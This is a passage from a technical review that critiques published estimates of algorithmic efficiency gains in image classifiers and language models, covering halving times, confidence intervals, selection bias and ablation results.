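Each year of progress adds α_year to C, and each doubling of compute adds ln 2 × α_compute. The halving time is how long the yearly additions take to match one doubling:

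T = ln 2 × α_compute / α_year = 0.693 × 0.154 / 0.159 = 0.67 years, or about 8 months

Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the equation to resampled lists of models and got a mean halving time of 8.95 months, with a 95% interval from 3.55 to 25.40 months. The mean is longer than 8 months at least partly because α_year is in the denominator. A refit with α_year close to zero produces a very long halving time, and no refit can produce a negative halving time to balance it.

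| | Halving time | Gain in one year | Gain in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast end of the interval | 3.55 months | 10.4× | about 15 billion× |
| From the fitted coefficients | 8.1 months | 2.8× | about 30,000× |
| Bootstrap mean | 8.95 months | 2.5× | about 11,000× |
| Slow end of the interval | 25.40 months | 1.4× | 26× |

The paper's headline claim is that algorithms for image classification improved more than twice as fast as Moore's law. At the slow end of the interval, they improved no faster than Moore's law with a two-year doubling time. Hernandez and Brown's 16-month estimate and Ho and colleagues' 8-month estimate for language models are both well inside the interval, so the vision data cannot show whether algorithms improved faster for images or for text.

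Progress in using data is even harder to detect. The interval for β_year includes zero, so better algorithms may or may not have raised the value of each image.

Erdil and Besiroglu also give a second interval for the same quantity. They write that algorithms expand effective compute by about 101% a year, with an interval from 24.6% to 215.2%. These percentages are the ratio α_year/α_compute, a growth rate in natural logarithms, so 101% means multiplying effective compute by e^1.01, or about 2.7, rather than doubling it. Converted to halving times, the interval runs from 3.9 to 34 months, while the first interval ends at 25 months. They do not explain the difference, but two sets of random resamples could easily produce it.

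### Why the interval is so wide

Fitting the equation means searching for the coefficients that make the observed accuracies most probable. Unlike a straight line, which has a single best fit, this equation can have several very different solutions that fit the data almost equally well. Erdil and Besiroglu attribute this to the small size and poor quality of their dataset. They do not describe the solutions, but two could arise if accuracy levels off among the larger models. The cause could be a shortage of images or a low return on extra compute, and the two explanations imply different values for α_compute.

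Between 2% and 5% of resamples end up at one of these other solutions, depending on the exact version of the equation. (According to the main text, the priors remove the problem, so it is unclear how much of it remains in the preferred version.) With only 100 resamples, that means two to five refits, about as many as a 95% interval discards at each end. If they all fall on the same side, the interval's endpoint on that side depends on whether the draw contained two of them or five. In that case, at a rate of 4%, a set of 100 would contain two or fewer about a quarter of the time, and the interval would then leave out the other solutions altogether.

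The coefficients α_compute and α_year also depend on each other, so Erdil and Besiroglu calculated the halving time within each resample. Combining the extremes of the coefficients' separate intervals would give halving times from 3 to 68 months, a much wider range than they reported.

Most of the models in the dataset also date from later years, so the early end of the trend depends on a few models, and a resample that misses several of them can change the slope a good deal. Training budgets grew over the same years, so the regression can separate better algorithms from bigger budgets only if the dataset includes models that used unusually much or unusually little compute for their time, and it has few of those. The author who replied on LessWrong gave this lack of variety and the small size of the dataset as the main reasons not to trust the regression outside the range of its data.

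It is also unclear whether their intervals are 90% or 95%. Their table labels the coefficient intervals "95% CI", but their text describes them as 90% intervals. They label the interval for the halving time as 95%. If it is really a 90% interval, and halving times follow a lognormal distribution, the 95% interval would run from about 3 to 31 months.

### A constant rate by assumption

The yearly terms add the same amount to C and D every year, so the fitted rate of progress is constant. Erdil and Besiroglu assumed this constant rate without testing it. They would have preferred to estimate a separate level of algorithmic quality for each year, but they had too few models from each year, so the estimates would have been too noisy. They warn readers not to conclude that innovation actually proceeded at a constant pace. A sudden jump would appear in separate yearly estimates, but the constant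 rate smooths it over the whole period.

The meaning of the yearly term is also disputed. One critic in the LessWrong discussion argued that algorithms improve because researchers spend compute on many experiments, not simply because time passes, so algorithmic progress would stop if compute stopped growing. Another participant replied that most of those experiments are small, and that developers usually know how a method will perform before they try it in a large run. The regression cannot resolve this disagreement because the only compute it includes is that of each model's own training run.

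The equation also uses the same α_compute for every design, so its estimate of yearly progress includes part of any scale-dependent gain. Gundlach and colleagues raise this problem for language models.

Using ImageNet as the benchmark biases the estimates towards fast progress. Researchers can tune their methods to ImageNet in ways that do not help with other pictures, and the regression counts that tuning as algorithmic progress. One of the researchers, writing on LessWrong, called ImageNet a bad benchmark for computer vision, which he and his colleague used only because newer and better tests have no results for older models. He cited research in which training a network to resist deliberately misleading images lowered its ImageNet score but made it better at other tasks after fine-tuning. He advised against using point estimates of around one doubling a year to forecast progress towards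 general AI.

Forecasters have used them anyway. No new estimate for image classifiers from 2025 or 2026 has turned up, and recent work relies on the figures from 2020 and 2022:

- The 16-month halving time appears in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) and again in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026), which uses it to project how quickly a model's error falls.
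- *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites Erdil and Besiroglu for growth of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or 2.5×.
- Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, combine existing rates of progress with counts of published papers to estimate how much progress a given research effort buys. They call the evidence for a constant rate quite weak.
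- Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks whether AI research could come to accelerate itself. He averages four estimates of efficiency growth and gives the 9-month vision figure a weight of one sixth.

The agreement between these works on the vision rate is therefore no evidence that the rate is right. There may also be little improvement left to measure. The best models already score above 90% on ImageNet, and the LessWrong author estimated that 1–2% of the pictures are wrongly labelled, so genuine improvements cannot raise accuracy to 100%.

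### AlexNet, ResNet and the vision transformer

The regression cannot show whether AlexNet was an outlier, because it measures progress only from AlexNet onwards. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* (2020) covers the years before, using error rates from the annual ImageNet competition. In 2010 and 2011, every team mislabelled at least 25% of the images. In 2012, AlexNet mislabelled 16.4%, and no other team got below 25%.

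The size of AlexNet's jump depends on how one measures error. AlexNet was 3 years ahead of the previous trend in the raw error rate, 4 years ahead in its logarithm, and 6 years ahead in its inverse. AI Impacts considers the last two measures more plausible, since cutting error from 50% to 49% is easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. All three results fall short of the 10 years that AI Impacts requires for a substantial jump.

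The test is fragile, however, because the competition had run only twice before AlexNet. Two earlier data points are the fewest AI Impacts accepts, and they give only one yearly change for calculating the old rate of progress. A six-year jump means AlexNet delivered about seven years of progress in one. If the old rate had been a little over a third lower, the same result would have counted as a ten-year jump. Error rates also combine the effects of better algorithms and more compute, so even a clear jump would not show the size of AlexNet's compute-equivalent gain.

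Two later designs are also natural candidates. ResNet, from 2015, added shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the layer, which made much deeper networks practical to train. The vision transformer, from 2020, cuts an image into patches and feeds them to a transformer as if they were words. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate how much of the improvement between such models came from algorithms, but their method cannot isolate the effect of either design.

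One way to divide an accuracy gain among algorithms, compute and data is to start with the older model's year, compute and data, switch these to the newer model's values one at a time, and note how much the predicted accuracy rises with each switch. The order of the switches affects the result, so the rises are averaged over all possible orders, which gives the Shapley value. For example, the fitted equation predicts 60.7% accuracy for AlexNet and 84.0% for an imaginary 2020 classifier trained on the same images with a thousand times the compute. If the year changes first, algorithms account for 17.7 points of the gain and compute for 5.7. If compute changes first, it accounts for 14.3 points and algorithms for 9.1. On average, algorithms account for 13.4 points, or 57% of the gain.

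| Older and newer model | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 64.9% | 35.1% | none |
| AlexNet to vision transformer (ViT-H/14) | 43.7% | 44.4% | 11.9% |
| ResNet-50 to vision transformer (ViT-H/14) | 35.2% | 43.4% | 21.4% |

The algorithmic share comes entirely from the release year, so the 64.9% doesn't measure how good ResNet was. The equation has no term for a network's architecture. A network from the same year with the same compute and data, but without ResNet's shortcut connections, would get the same share.

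Erdil and Besiroglu's figures for the total improvement are also inconsistent. They report an error reduction of 23.7 points from AlexNet to ResNet-50 and 10.9 points from ResNet-50 to the vision transformer, but only 24.8 points from AlexNet to the vision transformer. The last two figures imply about 14 points for the step to ResNet-50, so the 23.7 is probably a mistake. It is unclear whether this affects the percentages.

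An exceptional design could still stand out by scoring well above the accuracy the equation predicts for its year, compute and data, but its gain would have to be large because the models scatter widely around the trend. The random error has a standard deviation of about 0.115 in log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), or about 2.7 percentage points at AlexNet's accuracy. By the fitted equation, a model of AlexNet's size and date would need a compute-equivalent gain of 2.8× to be one standard deviation above the trend, and about 8× to be two above it.

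For the hypothetical 2020 classifier, one standard deviation corresponds to a gain of about 50×, or nearly four years of progress at a halving time of 8 months. Two standard deviations correspond to more than 300,000×. These gains are so large because, with only AlexNet's images to learn from, the equation caps accuracy in 2020 at about 87%, and extra compute adds little accuracy near that limit. A single later model could therefore save an enormous amount of compute and still not count as an outlier by this measure.

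Averaging over many models of one design would reduce the noise. A researcher could also add a term for vision transformers to the equation, but its effect would be hard to separate from those of the yearly term and the data terms, which the dataset already determines poorly. Vision transformers appear only in the last years of the data, and the largest ones also trained on more images.

Experiments avoid this problem, although the one that Erdil and Besiroglu cite is tiny. Karpathy added modern techniques step by step to the 1989 digit-reading network, and several modest improvements together more than halved its error rate without more compute or data. The techniques included dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and a newer rule for adjusting the parameters.

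ResNet may also have had its largest effect outside image classification. Ho and Whitfill point out that language models such as the transformer commonly use residual connections, the shortcuts that ResNet made popular, and that these owe much to work in computer vision. A measure that covers only ImageNet leaves out the compute that these shortcuts saved in training language models.

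## Trends fitted to published language models

Erdil and Besiroglu later applied their method to text with Anson Ho and six other researchers. The method suits language models better than image classifiers in one respect, because language-model loss has a well-studied scaling law. Ho and colleagues posted a preprint in March 2024 and published a revised version at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS later that year. Later work such as *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* usually quotes their figure of one halving every eight months. The estimates and intervals behind that figure differ between the two versions, and the published intervals are wider.

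### A scaling law with yearly terms

The starting point is Hoffmann and colleagues' law, in which one part of the loss shrinks with the number of parameters N and another with the amount of training data D. Ho and colleagues assume that better algorithms make each parameter and each token worth more as the years pass. A model from year Y then performs as if it had more of both:

N_eff = N × e^(α′(Y − Y₀))

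D_eff = D × e^(β′(Y − Y₀))

Y₀ is a reference year, and α′ and β′ are yearly growth rates. Putting the effective quantities into the scaling law, and leaving out the irreducible loss E, gives the equation that they fit:

L = (A/N^α) × e^(−α_year(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) × e^(−β_year(Y − Y₀))

Here α_year is α × α′ and β_year is β × β′. Each part of the loss falls a little every year even if nobody trains a larger model. The time in which algorithms halve the parameters or the data needed for a given loss follows from the coefficients, as it did for image classifiers:

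T_N = ln 2 × α / α_year

T_D = ln 2 × β / β_year

Training compute is roughly 6ND, so the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data add up to the growth rate of effective compute. Halving times are the inverse of growth rates, which means that their inverses add:

T_C = (1/T_N + 1/T_D)^(−1)

If algorithms halved the parameters needed every 24 months and the data needed every 12 months, they would halve the compute needed every 8 months.

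The preprint's coefficients are 0.068 for α, 0.004 for α_year, 0.040 for β and 0.036 for β_year. They imply a halving time of almost 12 years for parameters and about 9 months for data. Together these give a halving time of 8.7 months for compute. Nearly all the measured progress is therefore in data efficiency, and some of it may reflect cleaner training text.

### From 410 models to 231

Ho and colleagues collected about 410 models from 226 papers. Each had a reported perplexity on at least one of three standard texts: WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, which come from Wikipedia and share a test set, and the older Penn Treebank. They tested 25 models themselves. For about 370 models, they had the four values the equation needs, which are perplexity, publication date, parameter count and training set size.

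They then excluded models that they expected to scale differently, including models that look up documents while predicting, compressed models, and models distilled from larger ones. Their limit of three models per paper removed another 35 according to one passage and about 50 according to another. That left about 231 models, 103 of them transformers. Most of the rest were recurrent networks, an older design that processes text one token at a time.

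The models span eight orders of magnitude of compute, but about 80% of those with a known compute figure lie between 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, roughly what AlexNet used in 2012, and 10²² FLOP.

### Choosing one equation out of ninety

The equation has many defensible variants. Progress could act on parameters, on data or on both. The constants, exponents and yearly terms could be the same for all three test texts or different for each. The exponents could also differ between transformers and other networks, or change over time. Ho and colleagues tested 15 structures, each with six strengths of a penalty on large coefficients, for a total of 90 specifications. They judged each specification by how well it predicted a model left out of the fit.

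They chose structure 7, in which A and B vary by text but the exponents and yearly terms do not. Its mean squared error in the preprint was 0.0486, compared with 0.0485 for the best structure, which has more coefficients and gives each text its own rate of progress. Structure 7 gives a single rate, which is easier to interpret.

An error of 0.0486 means that the typical prediction misses the true loss by about 0.22. At a loss of 3, and with the paper's finding that loss falls roughly as compute to the power −1/20, that miss is equivalent to a factor of about four in compute, or 17 months of progress at the paper's estimated rate. Removing the yearly terms from Structure 7 raises the error only to 0.0631 and lowers the share of variation in loss that it explains from about 91% to about 88%. Most of the difference between good and bad language models in this dataset comes from their size and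 training data.

After Ho and colleagues corrected their data for the published version, structure 7 was no longer nearly tied for best. Its lowest error was 0.0468, compared with 0.0422 for the best structure, and ten of the other 14 structures predicted better. Ho and colleagues still describe it as performing essentially as well. The differences are modest, and wanting a single rate is a fair reason to keep it. But because they chose it for convenience, the spread of results across structures deserves more weight than the interval around structure 7 alone.

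They also tried an equation that uses only total compute, which gave halving times of one to five months. They rejected it because it treats parameters and data as interchangeable, which implies that a model with one parameter and 10²⁴ training tokens would perform as well as one with 10¹² parameters and 10¹² tokens. That objection holds however well the equation predicts. In the preprint, the equation's prediction error was 0.72, far worse than that of the alternatives. In the published version its error is 0.055, lower than that of the equation without yearly terms, although the accompanying text still describes it as far worse than the alternatives.

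### The preprint and the published version

The last column of the table converts the interval into a yearly saving in compute.

| Version and fit | Median halving time | Interval | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, structure 7 | 8.4 months | 4.5–14.3 (95%) | 1.8–6.3× |
| Preprint, ten best specifications | 7.8 months | 1.5–17.6 (95%) | 1.6–260× |
| Published, structure 7 | 6.1 months | 3.3–11.3 (90%) | 2.1–12× |
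| Published, thirteen structures | 7.5 months | 1.7–22.5 (90%) | 1.4–130× |

The published interval of 3.3–11.3 months is narrower than the preprint's 4.5–14.3 only because it is a 90% interval, not because the corrected data made the estimate more precise. In a footnote, Ho and colleagues give the 95% intervals, which are 2.4–14.8 months for structure 7 and 0.9–24.6 months across structures. Both are wider than their counterparts in the preprint. The range 1.7–22.5 is labeled a 95% interval in the main text but a 90% interval in the abstract. The abstract must be right, because the footnote gives a different 95% interval across structures.

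Ho and colleagues attribute the change to errors they fixed on a second pass through the data and to a new way of pooling the specifications. The preprint pooled the ten best combinations of structure and penalty, but according to its table of errors, those ten came from only five structures, several of which counted two or three times. The published version counts each structure once, with its best penalty, which is a better sample of the choices a careful analyst might make.

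The published abstract's estimate of eight months is close to the pooled estimate of 7.5 months, but structure 7 alone now gives 6.1 months. The published abstract gives a range of 2 to 22 months, whereas the web summary by Ho and colleagues on Epoch AI's site still gives the preprint's range of 5 to 14 months.

The fast ends of these intervals are hard to believe. A halving time of 0.9 months would mean that the compute needed falls 10,000-fold every year, and Ho and colleagues themselves say there is reason to doubt such values. The slow ends are more useful. Even a halving time of 22.5 months, an efficiency gain of about 1.4× a year, would be real progress, but slower than most users of the eight-month figure assume.

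### Nine years of compounding

Ho and colleagues estimate that between 2014 and 2023 better algorithms improved performance as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. This figure comes from compounding the pooled halving time of 7.5 months over nine years. Other halving times from the same analysis give very different totals.

| Fit | Fast end | Median | Slow end |
|---|---|---|---|
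| Preprint, structure 7 | 17 million× | 7,400× | 190× |
| Published, structure 7 | 7 billion× | 210,000× | 750× |
| Published, thirteen structures | about 10¹⁹× | 22,000× | 28× |

The median for the same equation rose from 7,400-fold to 210,000-fold between the two versions, mostly because of corrections that Ho and colleagues say are well within their stated uncertainty.

No pair of models in the dataset shows a 22,000-fold saving, or even a 10,000-fold one, and Ho and colleagues think it unlikely that any pair could. For a 2023 model to match a 2014 model with 22,000 times less compute, someone would have had to train a very large model in 2014, when nobody had the budget. The largest saving in Ho and colleagues' matched comparisons, which start in 2019, was about 100-fold.

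The saving might not appear if someone did make the comparison, because gains depend on scale. Recurrent networks can be more efficient than transformers when both are small, and some recent methods may bring little or no benefit in a tiny model. Ho and colleagues say their work gives no compelling evidence that an extremely small model trained with every modern technique could match a much larger one.

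They use the 22,000-fold figure to argue that compute contributed more than algorithms. They write that physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so effective compute grew 22-billion-fold. The million-fold figure is rough. Budgets that double every six months, the rate they cite, grow 260,000-fold in nine years, while a chart in the published version shows 17-million-fold growth. Gundlach and colleagues summarise the same result as more than four orders of magnitude from algorithms and seven from compute. With any of these figures, algorithms account for 38% to 44% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale.

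The uncertainty in the halving time matters more. If compute grew a million-fold, the preprint's interval for structure 7 implies that algorithms' share is between 28% and 55%, so either algorithms or compute could have contributed more. A Shapley analysis like the one for image classifiers gives algorithms a smaller share of the improvement between a 2012 recurrent network and GPT-3, at 19% in the preprint and 24% in the published version. Ho and colleagues say this only weakly supports their picture.

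### Where the uncertainty comes from

The equation itself creates some uncertainty because it models the loss as a sum of two parts, and a fit can make one part shrink faster over time and the other more slowly with almost no effect on the total. In the preprint, the interval for α_year runs from −0.058 to 0.032 and the interval for β_year from −0.002 to 0.080. Both include zero, so the data alone do not establish progress in using parameters or progress in using data. But refits that attribute more progress to one attribute less to the other, and the combined halving time is better determined than either of its components. The two yearly terms had a positive sum in 95% of a thousand refits. The other 5% do not necessarily imply that algorithms got worse, because the rate of progress is calculated by dividing each yearly term by its exponent, and the smaller exponent for data gives β_year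 more weight.

Compute and algorithms also improved together, as they did for image classifiers. If budgets had grown in exact step with the calendar, a regression could observe only the total yearly fall in loss and would have to guess how to divide it. The division follows a simple rule:

algorithmic progress = yearly fall in log loss / scaling exponent − yearly growth in log compute

Small changes in the scaling exponent can greatly change the estimated halving time. Suppose, hypothetically, that compute doubles every six months and the natural log of loss falls by 0.10 a year. An exponent of 0.05 then implies a halving time of 13.5 months, an exponent of 0.04 implies 7.5 months, and an exponent of 0.03 implies 4.3 months. These halving times cover almost the same range as the preprint's interval.

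The trend before 2017 is based on few models, and Ho and colleagues say their test for a change of pace around that year is underpowered.

The evaluations differ as well, and the differences are large compared with the trend. According to Ho and colleagues, a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%. They also list studies in which a single choice had an effect of that size or more:

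- Splitting text into parts of words instead of whole words lowered the perplexity of one recurrent network by about 30%, equal to more than three years of progress.
- Undoing the word-splitting artefacts in WikiText-103 lowered perplexity by about 10%.
- Adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to a fixed amount of training data lowered the perplexity of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59, which equals almost four years of progress.
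- Evaluating a model on larger jumps through the text, which is cheaper, can raise perplexity by about 10%.

Evaluation choices that vary at random only add noise. Ho and colleagues expect most of them to do so, and they argue that average evaluation practice cannot have changed by 10% every year. That seems right for the whole period, but a one-time change could still distort part of it. They point out that the switch to splitting text into parts of words probably exaggerates the improvement around the time of the first GPT models. The length of text that a model can take into account is another steady influence. By a rough calculation, its growth lowered loss each year by 10% to 60% as much as algorithmic progress did. It is reasonable to count this growth as algorithmic progress, but the growth also makes the models less comparable.

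### When the rate may be zero

Ho and colleagues also fitted structure 7 to the models that are not transformers, which make up a little over half of the data. In the preprint, the median halving time was 8.8 months, with a 95% interval from −30.6 to 34.8 months. A halving time of −30.6 months means that algorithms got worse, and the compute needed for a given loss doubled every 30.6 months.

No progress corresponds to an infinite halving time, which lies outside this interval, and a halving time of zero would mean infinitely fast progress, although the interval is easy to misread as running from slow decline through no progress to slow progress. A halving time of T months is a rate of 12/T doublings a year, so the refits inside the interval have rates above 0.34 or below −0.39 doublings a year, and the 5% outside it are the ones closest to no progress. Converting only the two ends into rates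 would give an interval from −0.39 to 0.34 doublings a year, which excludes the median estimate of 1.4.

The median has the same problem. Suppose five refits give rates of −0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 1.4 and 2 doublings a year. The median rate is 0.8, which is a halving time of 15 months. Converting the rates to halving times first gives −60, 60, 15, 8.6 and 6 months, with a median of 8.6 months. The median changes because the negative halving time, from the refit that showed a decline, sorts next to the shortest positive one.

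The published version gives a 90% interval of −11.7 to 8.0 months for the same subset. This means that nine in ten refits showed either progress of more than 1.5 doublings a year or a decline of more than one doubling a year, which is a sign of an unstable fit. It does not mean that the compute needed halved at least every eight months. The data are not sufficient to determine whether language models other than transformers became more efficient at all.

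An analyst can avoid the problem by calculating the interval for the rate and converting it to a halving time only if the whole interval is above zero. Ho and colleagues report that the combined halving time is always positive in their main analysis, so the conversion keeps the refits in order, though it still lengthens the slow end of the interval. In doublings a year, the preprint's interval for structure 7 runs from 0.8 to 2.7, with a median of 1.4.

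### Checks on the main estimate

Ho and colleagues repeated the analysis with several changes. Each entry in the table gives the median halving time in months, followed by the interval. The intervals are 95% for the preprint and 90% for the published version, except in the four rows on tokens seen, where both are 95%.

| Change to the analysis | Preprint | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Structure 7, no change | 8.4 (4.5–14.3) | 6.1 (3.3–11.3) |
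| Tokens seen, models with unknown passes dropped | 3.5 (1.4–20.9) | 3.0 (0.9–22.0) |
| Tokens seen, unknown passes set to one | 9.1 (4.8–16.9) | 1.7 (−7.3 to 20.2) |
| Tokens seen with diminishing returns, unknown dropped | 5.7 (1.7–28.0) | 3.4 (0.9–10.9) |
| Tokens seen with diminishing returns, unknown set to one | 9.2 (4.8–18.1) | 5.8 (2.4–16.4) |
| Irreducible loss included | 8.8 (4.2–18.7) | 5.4 (2.4–10.8) |
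| Correlation within papers included | 8.1 (2.9–13.8) | 4.5 (1.5–9.9) |
| Vocabulary size included | 8.0 (4.0–17.1) | 5.5 (2.6–11.8) |

The largest changes come from the definition of D. In the main analysis, D is the size of the training set, so a model that reads the same text ten times has the same D as one that reads it once. But the formula C ≈ 6ND needs the number of tokens processed. A reduction in data is an equal reduction in compute only if all models make the same number of passes, and some papers report between 100 and 1,000 passes. When Ho and colleagues counted every token seen and assumed a single pass wherever the number was unknown, they found no statistically significant progress in the published data.

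They consider this definition a poor one because repeated passes over the same text bring diminishing returns, and help much less after about four. They also suspect that the single-pass assumption, which affects about 100 models, is a bad guess. Both points are reasonable, and the variant with diminishing returns and the same assumption gives 5.8 months, close to the main estimate. Still, the medians in these four rows of the published version range from 1.7 to 5.8 months, all faster than the main estimate. This shows roughly how much an ordinary choice about data definitions matters.

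The check on irreducible loss is weaker evidence than it seems. It added a floor below which loss cannot fall, but the fitted floor for WikiText-103 was zero, so the equation hardly changed. The data are evidently not enough to estimate a floor. This may matter little for the halving time, though, because a floor shrinks the percentage effects of extra data and of an extra year in the same proportion, and the halving time depends only on their ratio.

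Models from the same paper tend to miss the trend in the same direction. Ho and colleagues' first collection included 14 models from a single paper on Meta's OPT family. The main analysis limits each paper to three models, while the check in the table keeps all of them and estimates how strongly their errors are correlated. The correlation was typically about 0.45, which Ho and colleagues call not very strong. But at that correlation, 14 models provide only about as much information about an average as two independent models would, and three provide about as much as 1.6. The limit of three was therefore a sensible precaution, though the main analysis still gives those three somewhat too much weight.

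The published version also sorts the models by training data. Around 85% had trained on the benchmark's training text but not its test text, and about 2% on neither. The rest had trained on both, so they had already seen the text used to test them. Fitting only the 85% gave 5.7 months, with an interval from 1.7 to 12.6.

These checks all use much the same models and equation. They show that the estimate does not depend on one particular choice, but they would not detect a bias that all the variants share.

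### Labs choose their compute

Such a bias could arise if developers decide how much compute to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) first assumes that algorithms improve over time and are equally good at every developer in a given year. This would rule out Anthropic having better algorithms than xAI in 2025, so Whitfill adds a hidden term, ε, which measures how much better or worse a developer's algorithms are than that year's average.

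If developers with good algorithms also use more data, the regression attributes part of the algorithms' effect to the data, because ε is unobserved. The fitted exponent β is then too high, and the estimate of algorithmic progress, β_year/β, is too low. If developers with good algorithms use less data, β is too low and the estimate of progress is too high.

To work out the size of the bias, Whitfill simplifies the equation by ignoring the parameter term and the irreducible loss:

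ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year(Y − Y₀) − βε

Let s be the covariance between ln D and ε, divided by the variance of ln D that remains after removing its trend over time. Whitfill's results can then be written as two short formulas:

fitted β = true β × (1 + s)

fitted progress + data growth = (true progress + data growth) / (1 + s)

Progress and data growth are both yearly rates in natural logarithms. If training sets double every year (a rate of 0.69) and true progress is 0.45, fitted progress is 0.83 when s is −0.25 and 0.22 when s is +0.25. Faster data growth increases the bias in measured progress because the sum on the right includes data growth.

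The sign of s is uncertain. Whitfill suggests that firms with the largest datasets may also have the best data engineering, which would make s positive. But a firm that already leads with a modest dataset has little reason to pay for a larger one, which would make s negative. Publication bias could also make s negative. Small models with ordinary scores are seldom worth publishing, so the small models in the literature may disproportionately be those with unusually good algorithms. This is a conjecture, but it is plausible for data collected from research papers.

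Whitfill then simulated the bias using the real dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' collection, with a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The regression estimated 16.5% a year when the correlation between ln D and ε was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These results depend on how much hidden quality varies between developers, which Whitfill had to assume. He warns against taking the exact numbers seriously.

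Whitfill compares estimates of the exponent β from experiments and from regression. Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments, and a later replication, put β at about 0.37. These experiments keep the algorithm fixed, so selection cannot affect them. Ho and colleagues' regression gives about 0.04. Dividing β_year by the larger exponent would make algorithmic progress about nine times slower, which Whitfill offers as a first-pass estimate of how much the regression overstates it. Because the factor applies to the yearly rate rather than the total gain, a halving time of eight months would become six years, and the 22,000-fold gain over nine years would shrink to about threefold.

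This probably overstates the problem. The calculation replaces β but keeps β_year as fitted, whereas Whitfill's own derivation shows that selection biases both. If selection alone had lowered the exponent from 0.37 to 0.04, 1 + s would be about 0.11. The preprint's coefficients give a fitted progress in data use of 0.9 a year. By the second formula, true progress would then be negative if training sets had grown by more than about 12% a year, and they grew far faster. Selection can therefore explain the whole gap only if algorithms for language models got worse between 2012 and 2023, which is implausible.

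Whitfill acknowledges that the gap has other possible explanations. Ho and colleagues noted the mismatch and attributed it to the range of their data. Between about 10¹⁹ and 10²² FLOP, Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law and an older one with a much smaller exponent have similar slopes, so it is hard to tell them apart using models in that range. The missing irreducible loss could also contribute. An exponent for the reducible part of the loss is larger than one for the whole loss, so combining Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent with Ho and colleagues' yearly term would mix two scales.

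The bias could also run the other way. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found slower algorithmic progress, 3.5× a year, when it estimated the effect of compute from all models at once than when it used families of models that share a recipe. The pooled fit counts some of the gains from better algorithms as effects of compute, and a positive s would bias Ho and colleagues' estimate in the same way. The comparison is loose because their yearly terms already absorb any part of the link between compute and algorithms that comes from both advancing over time.

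An estimate of a different quantity also counts against a ninefold cut. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses the time horizon defined by the research organisation METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model fails half the time. It divides the yearly growth of this horizon by the effect of compute on it and subtracts the growth in compute, the same calculation used to divide up the fall in loss. The result is about 3.5× a year, close to Ho and colleagues' figure. The paper estimates the effect of compute from two families of models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, so selection between developers does not distort it directly. But two families are limited evidence, as the paper cautions, and the figure includes improvements made after pre-training, which Ho and colleagues leave out, so pre-training alone may have improved more slowly.

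Ho and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply to Whitfill. Adding more published models would not settle the matter, because developers chose the compute for those models too. Whitfill suggests looking for something that changed how much compute developers used without changing their algorithms, or running experiments in which researchers assign the compute or the algorithm.

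## Experiments that change one component at a time

A regression on published models cannot show how much any single innovation contributed, because it averages all of a year's improvements into one rate. An analyst could add a term for one component, such as a new way of encoding word order, but new components tend to spread together. Meta's first Llama models, for example, adopted three of the components described below at once. The data are also too noisy, since the error in Ho and colleagues' equation for a language model's loss is typically equivalent to a factor of four in compute. To detect a gain of 1.4× at two standard errors, an analyst would need about 136 models with the component and another 136 without it, but the whole dataset has only 231 models.

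An ablation avoids these problems. Researchers train a model with and without a component, keep everything else the same, and compare the compute each version needs to reach a fixed loss. Because they set the compute themselves, the selection bias Whitfill describes cannot arise. The models are small because the researchers have to pay for every run.

### Reverting parts of a small transformer

Gundlach and colleagues ran their ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, in four steps:

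1. Train the transformer, with current standard components, on about 72 million tokens of web text.
2. Swap one component for an alternative, try at least three learning rates, and train again.
3. Record how much compute each version needs to reach a loss of 5.3 on held-out text, the lowest loss that every version achieved.
4. Divide the compute of the less efficient version by that of the more efficient one.

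A loss of 5.3 is a perplexity of 200, the same uncertainty as choosing evenly among 200 candidates for the next token. Each run takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, about 1/300 of what AlexNet used in 2012.

The experiments varied five kinds of component. The activation function is a non-linear function that each layer applies to its intermediate values. Positional encoding gives the network the order of the tokens, either by adding a wave pattern to each token (sinusoidal) or by rotating its internal representation by an angle that depends on its position (rotary). Normalization rescales the values passing through the network to keep them from becoming too large or too small. The learning-rate schedule sets how the size of the parameter updates changes during training. The optimizer is the rule that calculates those updates. The simplest, SGD, uses one step size for all parameters, while Adam and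 its variant AdamW adapt the step size to each parameter.

| Component | Change | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization | After each block → before it | 1.87× |
| Optimizer | SGD → AdamW | 1.67× |
| Positional encoding | Sinusoidal → rotary | 1.44× |
| Activation function | GeLU → SwiGLU | 1.17× |
| Normalization | LayerNorm → the simpler RMSNorm | 1.09× |
| Learning-rate schedule | Between three common schedules | under 1.05× |
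| Optimizer | Adam → AdamW | about 1× |

The seven gains from experiments that change one component at a time are the closest thing to a sample of ordinary algorithmic gains. None reaches 2×, and the median is 1.17×. The sample is skewed, with four gains below 1.2× and the other three accounting for about 84% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

The seven comparisons cover fewer than seven independent innovations, because two concern normalization and two concern optimizers. They also mix periods: the original 2017 transformer already trained with Adam, so the 1.67× gain over SGD is not an improvement made since then.

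The figures also depend on the test conditions. For rotary encoding, Gundlach and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of 10% to 30%, compared with their own 44%, and they expect the effect to vary with context length, which was only 128 tokens in their test. For SGD, they used settings from a study that had found a much smaller gap to Adam, and they could hardly scale up an SGD-trained transformer with more than 128 sequences per step. The 1.67× figure therefore depends on how well researchers have learned to tune SGD as well as on how good the update rule is.

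### Why the gains do not multiply

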